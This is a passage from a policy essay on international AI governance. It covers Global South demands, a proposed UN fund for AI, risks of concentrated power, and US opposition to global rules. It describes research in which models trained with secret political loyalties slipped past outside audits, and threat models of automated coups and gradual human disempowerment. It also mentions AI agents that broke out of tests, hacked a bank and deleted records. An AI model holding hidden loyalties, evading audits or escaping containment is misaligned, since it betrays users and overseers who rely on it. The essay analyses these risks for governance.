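Buyers could get some of what they want through contracts instead. Cai and Guan recommend clauses that stop a supplier from locking a country into its products. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the November summit that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government needs an off switch as a condition of purchase. A supplier might refuse these terms to a country of fewer than 300,000 people,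 but refusing would be harder if the whole Caribbean bought its AI together.

A proposal mentioned in the same newspaper would have countries in a region share graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. Sharing makes sense because a small country would leave its own expensive cluster idle for much of the day. The members would have to agree on who hosts the processors, who pays for the electricity and whose work goes first, and the host could cut off its neighbours. Sharing would still be an improvement for a country that now depends on a single foreign company, provided the members can enforce their agreement.

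The South Centre and the Global South Alliance disagree about how far national rules should vary. The South Centre wants "interoperability, not uniformity", meaning that national systems should work together while each government stays free to choose its own rules. The Alliance also supports interoperability but fears that companies will use it to bring weaker safeguards to poorer countries, or to test harmful systems where the law is lax. It therefore wants human rights protections that apply everywhere. A rule on test methods could satisfy both, but no rule could let governments choose their own protections and also guarantee a common minimum.

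### The proposed global fund

The most concrete proposal is a Global Fund for AI, which a UN advisory body recommended in September 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide". In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres estimated that the fund would need $1 billion to $3 billion to start. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he used the $3 billion figure and said it was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026).

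The 2025 report sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have poor connectivity, little data and hardly any experts. Tier 1 countries have basic computing at a university or government institution, a small group of specialists, and trials of AI in areas such as health and farming. Tier 4 countries develop their own large models. The fund would mainly help countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. It would pay for skills, computing power and data, and for adapting existing models and preparing a national strategy. Private investors seldom lend to these countries because the returns are too low for the risk.

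A $3 billion fund would buy little computing power for each country. The recipients would mostly come from a group of 92 states that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked or small islands. Split equally, the money would give each about $33 million, enough for roughly 1,000 H100 chips at 2025 prices but not for electricity, buildings or staff as well. Guterres's report suggests starting more cheaply, with a small amount of local computing and cloud services for the rest. Many countries would then be renting from the same foreign suppliers, so the fund could improve their access without reducing their dependence.

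The plan for raising the money is also optimistic. Technology platforms might donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require between $6 trillion and $30 trillion of transactions. The report's model is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but that took almost two decades, and passengers had to pay. Another option is to issue bonds like those that finance Gavi, an alliance for vaccinating children in poor countries, which Gruver-Barr and LaForge had already suggested as a model for AI. These bonds would make money available sooner, but donor governments would first have to make binding promises to repay the investors.

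No such promises have appeared. According to the United Nations, Guterres launched a network for capacity building and pressed for the fund at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. The network had 27 centres in five regions by November, when WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) still described the fund as a proposal. The closing declaration of the Barbados summit sought initial commitments of around $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung reports that it named no donors. In 2023, Gruver-Barr and LaForge noted that rich countries had fallen billions of dollars short on their climate pledges, and concluded that direct payments for AI were "a non-starter".

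### Four national approaches

Developing countries want different things from AI rules, partly because their resources differ so much. Cai and Guan sort these countries into four main types, based on what they can do and what they put first.

| Type | Examples | Capability | Approach to AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal | Low to medium | Use AI for farming, health and education, and avoid costly compliance too early |
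| Rule-balancing | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia | Medium | Use flexible regional guidelines to avoid choosing between EU, US and Chinese rules |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Medium to high | Build their own computing power and promote their own rules |
| External-embedding | Pacific island states, Caribbean states | Low | Adopt templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies |

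These differences affect almost every demand described above. The global fund would do little for India, which is far beyond tier 1 and cares more about its industry and its influence over standards. Kenya has more use for the fund. A duty to transfer technology might make India a donor. Singapore can already send experts to a standards meeting, while a Pacific island state might need funding for the flight and for someone to do the official's job in the meantime.

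Cai and Guan therefore expect countries in the Global South to negotiate in loose coalitions rather than as one bloc, with each coalition formed around a particular issue, such as affordable computing, open models, data in local languages or AI in public services. That seems likely, and it weakens any claim to speak for the Global South as a whole.

The categories are rough. Cai and Guan treat them as policy positions at a given moment and allow a country to fit more than one. Barbados would count as external-embedding, meaning that it mostly takes its rules from others, but Mottley's demands for liability and an off switch did not come from a European template. The Fudan report also presents Chinese policy favourably, including the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, and China's government promotes a development-centred approach to AI. This is a reason for caution about the report's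 comparison of the great powers, though it matters less for the differences between Kenya and India.

### An AI problem or a development problem?

Critics can accept that all these inequalities exist and still deny that AI rules should address them. Poor countries also lack electricity, clinics and engineers, and these shortages predate language models. Cai and Guan lend this view some support by describing the AI divide as an intensified form of the older digital divide. A finance minister with $33 million to spend might reasonably prefer power lines. Development banks already lend for power lines, and AI negotiators have no special knowledge of them.

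The claim about access has a serious problem. The test for ranking dangers counts only the harm that international rules can remove, but much of the gap in access depends on domestic budgets, ordinary aid and falling prices, which a rule on AI can do little to change. The part of the gap that is specific to AI is smaller and includes test data in local languages, experts who can examine a model, and fair terms for the use of a country's data.

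The claim about rule-setting power is much stronger. Ghana cannot gain a vote on export controls or a seat on a foreign committee by expanding its electricity supply or passing national laws. Only the states and organisations that run these processes can change who takes part. However, it is difficult to show how much harm exclusion causes, because an excluded country might have agreed to the same standard anyway.

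AI rules can also create inequality. Gruver-Barr and LaForge, like Sinha, worry that licences for AI models would protect the companies already in front. A licence that costs $5 million in tests and legal fees could put a start-up in Nairobi out of business. Even if negotiators leave inequality to the development banks, they would still have to avoid making it worse, so people from places like Nairobi should be able to comment on draft rules about other dangers. But this argument is not enough by itself to put inequality at the top of the agenda.

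### Fairness abroad and at home

Governments that ask for an equal voice abroad sometimes deny one to their own citizens. A ruler can denounce foreign control of data at a meeting in Geneva while using imported cameras to track journalists at home. The word "sovereignty" is convenient for such governments because it can mean either independence from foreign companies or freedom from criticism.

Meeting the demand for control over national data could benefit governments without benefiting their citizens. Suppose a government declares hospital records a sovereign resource and sells them to a foreign laboratory. The country gets paid, which is what the South Centre wants, but the patients may get nothing and may never learn of the sale. For them, it makes little difference whether a company took the records or their own health ministry sold them. The South Centre does ask for individuals and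 communities to share in AI's benefits, but its statement to the Dialogue never mentions human rights or surveillance.

Civil groups from the same countries are much more direct. The Global South Alliance wants moratoriums on the development, sale and government purchase of AI systems that are incompatible with human rights law, including those for mass surveillance. It also asks for independent data protection authorities, human rights assessments before deployment, and remedies for people whom AI systems harm. These demands would restrict governments in the Global South as well as foreign companies, so rich countries are not the only ones bringing concern about rights to the talks.

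A government that spies on its citizens can still be right that it had no part in writing a standard. Its spying is a reason to attach conditions to help, which the proposed fund could do by tying payments to agreed results, such as a working data protection authority. If donors alone chose the conditions, recipients would once again have to follow rules made elsewhere. Donors could reduce that problem by relying on human rights treaties the recipients have already ratified and by letting local civil groups help judge whether governments comply.

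## The case for putting concentrated control over AI first

People who put concentrated control first fear that AI could let a few people rule without having to keep soldiers, officials or workers on their side. A government that spies on its citizens needs technicians to install the cameras, analysts to study the footage and police officers to make the arrests, and any of them might refuse, leak or work slowly. The fear is that AI could do all of this work without any of this resistance.

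Preventing loss of control over AI would not remove the danger of concentrated power and might increase it, because a would-be dictator needs AI that reliably follows orders. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that unreliable AI discourages people from using it to seize power, since it might turn on them. Making AI reliable would also remove that deterrent.

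Wider access to AI would not by itself prevent concentrated control. Every citizen could have an excellent AI assistant while one person controlled the systems that the army, the tax office and the courts relied on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe, and that the result depends partly on whether people can contest decisions and hold those in charge to account.

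### Ruling without helpers

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. 80,000 Hours uses these examples to show that anyone with a large project has had to convince many people that it is at least acceptable, which they would not need to do if the workers were AIs.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. That need gave rulers a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. States funded mainly by oil depend less on their people, and their rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way.

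The need for helpers also makes it hard to seize power illegally. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through 20 people, each with a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 12%. If AI that always obeys replaces 15 of them, the chance rises to about 59%. Real officers watch one another, so one refusal can quickly lead to others, but replacing officers with AI leaves fewer people who could refuse first.

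An automated coup could begin with military AI that its makers trained to obey the head of state instead of the law, or with a hacker who took over many military systems at once. A small force might be enough, since a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out. However, 80,000 Hours concedes that mature democracies almost never have coups.

So far the evidence that AI is replacing people concerns jobs. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, cites a Stanford study of the jobs that generative AI affects most. In those jobs, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in relative terms, but employment of experienced workers held steady. Some employers evidently need fewer beginners, but that is far from a state being able to do without its people. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that the share of US output paid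 to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century. A rapid fall in that share would make this mechanism much more plausible.

### Secret loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty works normally for its users but quietly favours someone else. The leaders of an AI company could train one, and so could a foreign government that hacked the company's computers. If such a system helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and an army or a ministry might end up using some of them.

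In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built hidden loyalties to a politician into test models and found that outside audits mostly missed them, while checks of the training data caught them. This shows such loyalties are possible, though not that any company has created one. It also suggests auditors need to see how a company trained its model. Even then, they are more likely to catch a rogue employee than a chief executive, who could decide which data they see.

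### A lasting lead

The first developer to automate its own research might improve its systems so quickly that rivals a few months behind never catch up. 80,000 Hours describes how such a developer could in theory outgrow the rest of the world. If a company earned 1% of the world's income and grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would have half of all income after about 12 years and 99% after about 24. Governments would have a long time to tax it or break it up, but they might no longer be able to.

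A lead might bring political power much sooner. In a fictional scenario in the same guide, a company called Apex gains that power without a coup. It uses its lead to win three of the nine seats on a government council that controls American AI, and it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president tries to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's models predict economic collapse and a Chinese victory, and the president's proposal fails.

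The AI market is already narrow. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through developer interfaces. But customers can still switch among them, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that the closest Chinese company is only about six months behind the United States. A decisive lead would therefore require AI research to speed up so much that rivals could not close a six-month gap.

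### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues are most worried that people could gradually lose influence without anyone seizing power. In their scenario, companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that let AI decide. Wages fall as AI takes over the work, so people have less to spend and markets respond less to what they want. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, and officials who rely on AI to draft laws gradually stop understanding the laws. All of this could happen even if each AI system does exactly what its operator asked.

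The obvious remedies can make matters worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think people might live in great comfort for some time while losing their influence. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford basic necessities.

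This process overlaps with the passive kind of loss of control, and it may not leave any human in charge, because company heads and presidents would also have to delegate more to AI to keep up with their rivals. It still belongs with concentrated control because making each AI system obedient would not stop it, and because its first stages would shift money and influence from workers to the owners of AI.

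Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People organise, strike and vote, and their resistance can slow a technology or change its direction. Americans are already resisting data centres, and 65% of registered voters oppose having them built in their area, according to a Marist poll reported in MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, because strikes work only while employers need workers, and Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

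### Control over the companies

Legal scholars make a less speculative version of the case, about power that companies already have. Chesterman accepts that states keep formidable powers, such as export controls on chips, but sees the concentration of frontier AI in a few private firms as the greatest barrier to coordinated action. In the Global Digital Compact, for example, states promised to bring their digital laws into line with international law but only called on technology companies to respect human rights. Chesterman (2025) had earlier complained in *Silicon Sovereigns* that debates about utopia and doom leave out who gains, who loses and who decides.

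On 28 September 2026 OpenAI held back its Astra 6.1 model because it had failed internal safety tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). The decision may well have been right, but OpenAI both ran the tests and made the decision. The next day's White House accord left this arrangement in place. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord requires an outside auditor but does not specify who chooses the auditor or what standards apply. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor quoted by MercoPress, objected that companies could still "define what counts as safety".

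Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, argues that politicians are losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology itself. He was responding to 22 political leaders who, on 21 September, called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and asked UN members to explore a new institution to set standards (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)). According to cash.ch, a Swiss financial news site, he said a global treaty would take years, while the European Union and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing laws and making developers liable. He expects that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end their irresponsible behaviour.

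Spielkamp's argument about speed is persuasive. Penalties could also reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because an executive who might go to prison has a strong reason to test a model properly. They would do less to prevent the concentration of power, since a company can gain enormous power without breaking any law. Punishing an executive also wouldn't help much if an AI system had already permanently escaped human control.

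### Who benefits from warnings of extinction

In May 2023, a group of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the fast.ai website, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that technology has mostly endangered people when its owners used it to gain power and wealth. They argued that the industry leaders who had signed were in the best position to do this, and that the rules those leaders proposed would strengthen them further. They also thought that a "rogue human" with AI's help could cause any given harm long before a rogue AI could.

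Later events have weakened part of this argument. Lazar and colleagues believed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a major scientific advance. Since then, AI agents have broken out of tests and attacked real companies. Their point about power has held up better, since the same companies were still setting their own safety rules in September 2026. But a warning does not always strengthen the person who gives it. For example, Bengio's proposals to the Security Council would put company decisions under outside control.

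Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, explain why companies might prefer to talk about superintelligence. If it stays under control, their profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter, so the subject threatens their business less than a discrimination lawsuit would. Like Sinha, Loi and colleagues distrust calculations that multiply an enormous harm by a guessed probability, because they make any present human rights violation look trivial.

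That criticism also applies to part of the case for putting concentrated control first. Nobody can calculate the chance of an automated coup either, and 80,000 Hours grew out of effective altruism, the movement whose methods Loi and colleagues criticise. The arguments about existing company power don't need such calculations, so they are easier to defend, although the harms they describe are less extreme.

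### Domestic and international rules

A country with authority over the AI companies can adopt many of the rules that follow from this view on its own. Liability is the clearest example, since American and European courts can make a developer pay for damage its AI causes. States without that authority, such as the island whose bank lost its records, would need a treaty obliging the supplier's country to enforce their courts' judgments.

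Competition law also works mainly within one country. A regulator can block a merger, or stop a cloud company from favouring its own AI models. But a government may be afraid to weaken its leading company while a rival country strengthens its own, as in the Apex scenario. Only an agreement between the two countries would remove that fear, and neither could easily check that the other was keeping to it.

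Checks on government use matter because a state can abuse AI as badly as a company can. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends laws that automatically end emergency AI systems after a set time, independent boards that can withdraw permission, and public reports on what the state does with AI. But the governments that most need such limits are the least likely to adopt them. International human rights law could add some outside pressure, but the UN's new AI bodies can't help with military AI, the most dangerous case, because it is outside their remit.

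Rules aimed only at frontier AI would also miss much of the problem. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across political regimes and finds features that enable authoritarianism, such as vast merged databases and gaps in oversight, in democracies as well as autocracies. These systems need not be accurate or advanced, so a threshold based on computing power would not cover them.

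Companies can sometimes restrain governments. Chesterman recounts that Anthropic clashed with the US Department of Defense in early 2026 after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that its Claude model not be used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* presents the clash as one example of states capturing companies whose technology has become critical. Relying on a chief executive's conscience is risky, but 80,000 Hours warns that giving all oversight to the executive branch could make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so.

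Transparency about internal models would help against both risks. Companies use some models they have not released, so outsiders may not know how far ahead a company is. The few countries that host frontier developers could require them to tell legislators and auditors what these models can do, who uses them and what instructions they follow. These countries could also protect employees who report wrongdoing. Other countries would benefit only if the host governments shared what they learned.

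Gradual disempowerment has the strongest claim to an international rule. A country that limits automation to protect its people's influence may fall behind countries that don't, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could then be the ones whose citizens have the least say. Addressing most of the other dangers depends mainly on whether Washington, Brussels and Beijing will restrain their own companies and officials. Under the test for ranking dangers, concentrated control could therefore be among the gravest threats from AI and still rank fairly low for international rules. That ranking would leave people elsewhere dependent on governments they can't elect.

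### Sharing control without spreading the danger

Dispersing control could increase the number of actors able to cause a catastrophe. If each organisation holding a dangerous system has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, the yearly risk is about 3% with three organisations and about 40% with 50. 80,000 Hours accepts that a single developer would also feel less pressure to neglect safety, and that complete dominance by one country would end the risk of war between great powers.

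But reaching that position might be extremely dangerous, because states that expected one winner to take everything would have more reason to gamble or attack before they lost. A monopoly would also leave everyone dependent on the character of whoever held it.

The calculation assumes that sharing control means giving more people the power to act alone. A country could instead require several people to agree before anyone uses a dangerous system. If a company, a court and a legislative committee must all approve, adding a fourth body makes misuse harder. 80,000 Hours similarly recommends giving wide access to the best AI where that is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors.

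Joint approval would slow the response to an emergency, and it protects nobody if one person appoints everyone who must approve. It also requires tight security, because anyone who steals a copy of the model can use it without approval.

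## The case against new global rules

A government can take loss of control, unequal access and concentrated power seriously and still oppose a new international authority for AI. It might argue that national governments can build the expertise they need and learn from one another, while a global body would slow useful technology and give rivals influence over the leading country's industry. Some opponents add that people exaggerate the most serious dangers. The United States government has made all these arguments, and its opposition matters more than most countries' because many frontier AI companies are American.

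The United States opposed global governance of AI before the AI incidents of 2026. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally rejects" it, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, as quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026). Kratsios repeated the point to the Council the next day. Russia partly agreed, with its deputy ambassador saying that people must keep control of AI but that each state should choose its own controls, as Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

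### The argument for national rules

Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, gives the fullest version of the American case. He argues that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people, and he prefers rules for specific uses and sectors, made by updating existing law. A program that reads X-rays can fail in different ways from one that approves loans, and health ministries and bank supervisors already know a good deal about those failures. A single global rule for both would probably be too vague to help or too strict for one of them.

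National rules also limit the damage from a bad rule. If 50 countries regulate medical AI in different ways, they can compare the results and copy whatever works. A single global rule would leave them with nothing to compare, and they would be stuck with it until enough governments agreed to change it. Kratsios worries that fear could stop the world from using AI, as he thinks it did with nuclear power for decades.

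The test for ranking dangers left out the harm a rule can do, which opponents think is large. As an invented example, suppose a new diagnostic system would save 20,000 lives a year, and a global approval process delays it by six months. The delay leads to 10,000 deaths. If the process has a one-in-1,000 chance of catching a fault that would have killed a million people, it saves 1,000 lives on average, a tenth of the number lost to the delay. If the chance is one in 50, it saves 20,000 on average, twice the number lost. An opponent of global approval can therefore accept that a disaster is possible and still object, if they believe the process would rarely prevent it.

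Kratsios also says that centralised control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. This is a serious objection for people who worry about concentrated power, because a body that could shut down any frontier model worldwide would be very hard to restrain. The objection hardly applies to an office that collects incident reports.

The best evidence that national expertise can work comes from Britain. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, shares its research and works closely with the United States and the leading labs, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in the same speech the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said Britain was working towards a single set of global principles and standards. Britain set up the first such institute, yet its government evidently doesn't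 think national institutes are enough.

### What the leader could lose

"Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Trump wrote on social media the day before his UN speech, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. He believes that the United States is well ahead of China and must stay there. Anyone who shares that belief has several reasons to distrust a global regulator. The United States would have one vote among 193 if the regulator worked like the General Assembly. Inspectors from rival states might learn how American models work. Delay would also hurt the leading country most. A six-month review that China ignored could use up the whole lead that Scher and colleagues estimate the United States has.

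Rules might also bind the two countries unequally. An American company that broke an international rule would risk lawsuits, leaks to journalists and questions in Congress. A company in a more closed state could break the same rule with less chance of exposure.

These are good reasons to refuse a regulator that the United States can't control, but weaker reasons to refuse an agreement it helps write, such as the MIRI draft, which would give the United States and China the leading role. They also depend on the winner of the race being able to control the AI it has built.

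The argument also has little appeal outside the leading country. Ghana and Germany don't lose an AI race if American companies slow down, and they might gain time to catch up. Kratsios therefore needs other arguments abroad. In India he said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, which overlaps with the worry about expensive licences.

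### Are the warnings exaggerated?

Trump told the General Assembly that the people who now say AI will kill everyone are the same people who said global warming would do so within 12 years. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that, after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump had called the existential threat a "hoax" and said that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. The climate comparison is a poor argument, because some people's bad predictions about the climate are little evidence about AI, and several of the loudest warnings about AI now come from people who build it.

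Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta make a better case for carrying on at full speed. Huang has called the fears overblown, and both men stress that each company is responsible for the safety of its own products, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Their view has some commercial logic. A company whose agents delete databases or break into other people's computers will lose customers, so it has a reason to fix the fault even if no regulator tells it to.

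That works best when the customer suffers the harm, notices it and can buy from someone else. It does much less for the island pensioners, who never chose the agent that delayed their money. Huang also has an interest in speed, because Nvidia sells the chips used in the race. His interest in speed and Amodei's interest in a slowdown are both reasons to check their claims carefully.

The claim that people exaggerate AI's worst dangers can justify rejecting a ban on training large models, but not rejecting every global rule. However small the risk of extinction is, criminals already use AI, and many of them attack across borders.

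### What the United States does at home

A government that wants each country to regulate AI for itself has to show that it can do so at home. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, Kratsios told the Council that the United States has worked with frontier labs to test new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for security flaws, and clarified how existing law covers harmful uses. Trump said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely and that law enforcement could rein it in if necessary.

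A June 2026 executive order also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now has licensing in practice.

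The White House accord of 29 September commits the companies to less. Trump signed this voluntary code along with Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to meet to set common safety standards, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. Musk compared the arrangement to companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than each company grading only its own, according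 to Hürriyet Daily News.

Kratsios warns that a focus on safety protects established companies from competition, yet the accord gives six of those companies the job of drafting safety standards. A smaller rival could later have to meet those standards, because the signatories accepted that turning the accord into law might make sense.

American policy is consistent with Kratsios's central claim, which is about who should govern AI, though it may not fit every part of the US position. A government can test models before release, threaten companies with prosecution and refuse a UN regulator without contradicting that claim. Early access to models even supports the claim, because it lets officials learn what the models do.

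American policy is harder to reconcile with Kratsios's promise of "permissionless innovation", since the government has used export controls to take models off the market. It is also hard to reconcile with the "hoax" claim, because the accord Trump signed requires companies to take precautions against loss of control. They have to monitor whether their models do what people intend and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Trump could reply that he rejects only the predictions of extinction and accepts that smaller failures happen. That would make his position consistent, but he would then need a reason to think the failures will stay small.

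The demand for local governance is also hard to reconcile with American controls on chip exports, which shape AI in countries whose citizens have no vote in American elections. Kratsios told his audience in India that Trump had repealed an earlier export framework that placed India in a second tier. India's position improved only because the American government changed its policy.

### Harm that comes from abroad

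Bengio told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* points out that American sovereignty, for example, would not stop a pandemic that began with a biological weapon made abroad with AI's help.

National rules can fall short even when every regulator is honest and skilled. Suppose a test would cost the developer's country $40 million and prevent $100 million of expected damage, $80 million of it abroad. A government that counts only its own citizens' losses sees a $20 million benefit and skips the test, leaving the world as a whole $60 million worse off. Sharing good practice won't help, because the government already knows how to run the test and has decided it isn't worth the money.

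A global regulator could order the test, but so could the developer's own government if it had to count foreign losses. Under a liability treaty, victims abroad could recover their $80 million from the developer, which would give the company its own reason to pay for the test. National courts could enforce the treaty, so no international body would need power over the models. The case against a new authority is therefore much stronger than the case against all new rules.

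The United States already accepts some cooperation of this kind. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw possible benefits in working with other countries on certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Washington has also discussed a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. These arrangements let the United States choose its partners and leave when it likes, but a small state harmed by an American company's mistake has no similar choice.

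UN officials say Washington is attacking something they have not proposed. After Kratsios's 2025 speech, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, replied that sovereign states would still regulate AI and that the new UN bodies would only give them a place to cooperate, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Neither body can make binding rules.

Kratsios said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). He has a point that talks can lead there, since human rights norms also began with weak commitments, and Guterres now wants a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. But the United States can refuse to ratify a treaty and holds a veto in the Security Council, so it could take part in early talks and still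 reject whatever comes later.

### Countries without experts

Kratsios advised other governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The UN's scientific panel found that most of these governments are starting far behind, and Kratsios himself said in India that developing countries lack money and technical skill.

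Building separate expertise in every country would also be wasteful, because much of the work would consist of running the same tests on the same few models. If each of the UN's 193 members hired 20 evaluators at $400,000 a year, roughly what a leading developer advertises for an entry-level job, salaries for all 3,860 would come to about $1.5 billion a year. Many governments would pay less, but they would then struggle to hire people who could find faults the developer had missed.

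Countries could avoid this by relying on tests from Britain or the United States, which requires no new authority. But they would have to trust the testers, and tests designed for American or British users may miss faults that matter elsewhere, such as errors in Yoruba. They would also need to see the results. In November 2026 the US administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without that information, other governments can't copy the framework.

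The United States offers practical help. In India, Kratsios announced that American agencies and a new World Bank fund would help developing countries pay for American AI, and that a branch of the Peace Corps, the US volunteer service, would send people to help them use it. He promised that buyers would own the infrastructure and keep sensitive data within their borders. That could be a real improvement for a country that now rents everything from a foreign cloud company, and the money might arrive long before anyone contributes to the UN's proposed fund.

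But the programmes he announced help countries buy and use AI, and none trains foreign regulators. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, also wants every region to build its own computing power and models. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports him saying that countries must be able to audit the models they use, so that they don't depend on "a handful of private actors". Under the American offer, the island in the earlier example could own the data centre that runs its bank's agent, but its central bank would still have nobody who could find out why the agent deleted the records.

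## The case for pursuing the concerns together, and whether attention is scarce

The island's central bank needs someone who can examine an AI agent, whether it worries more about loss of control or about dependence on a foreign supplier. People who want governments to pursue the concerns together think such overlap is common. They argue that countries with weak institutions suffer most when systems built elsewhere fail, so safety is in their interest too. They also expect countries to put little effort into safety rules they had no part in writing. Critics reply that negotiators have limited time, so any attention they give to one concern is taken from the other.

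### Why poorer countries have a stake in safety

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) starts from weaknesses that many of these countries share: weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict, economies that depend on cheap labour and exports, and high trust in technology. The paper argues that AI that matches people at most paid work could then make poor countries poorer, their wars deadlier and their dictatorships more durable. Such AI could also expose their people to manipulation and marginalise their cultures further. It could even act against human values, with results that might include human extinction.

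The economic argument is that AI could erode the advantage poorer countries get from cheap labour. Companies in rich countries have moved telemarketing and IT support to places where wages are low. Once AI can do this work, those companies can bring it home and automate it, and better robots might later let them do the same with factory work. Poorer countries would lose export income while richer countries, with better infrastructure and more skilled workers, collect most of the gains in productivity. Workers in rich countries may lose their jobs too, but cheap labour was never their countries' main advantage in trade.

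Myanmar shows how quickly a foreign technology can change a country. Fewer than 1% of its people had internet access in 2011, and about 44% had it by 2020. They gained information and new ways to earn money, but some used online platforms to spread hate speech, which made ethnic violence worse.

Only the last of the six harms is loss of control. The other five could happen with AI that does exactly what its users want, so they give poorer countries a reason to care about powerful AI but not to put loss of control first. The point about weak institutions also matters less as the imagined disaster gets bigger. Human extinction would kill people in Norway as well as Niger, despite Norway's excellent civil service.

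The argument is much stronger for failures that a competent government could contain, such as an agent that spreads through hospital computers. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer incidents, compared with six in low-income countries. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cites these World Bank figures in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

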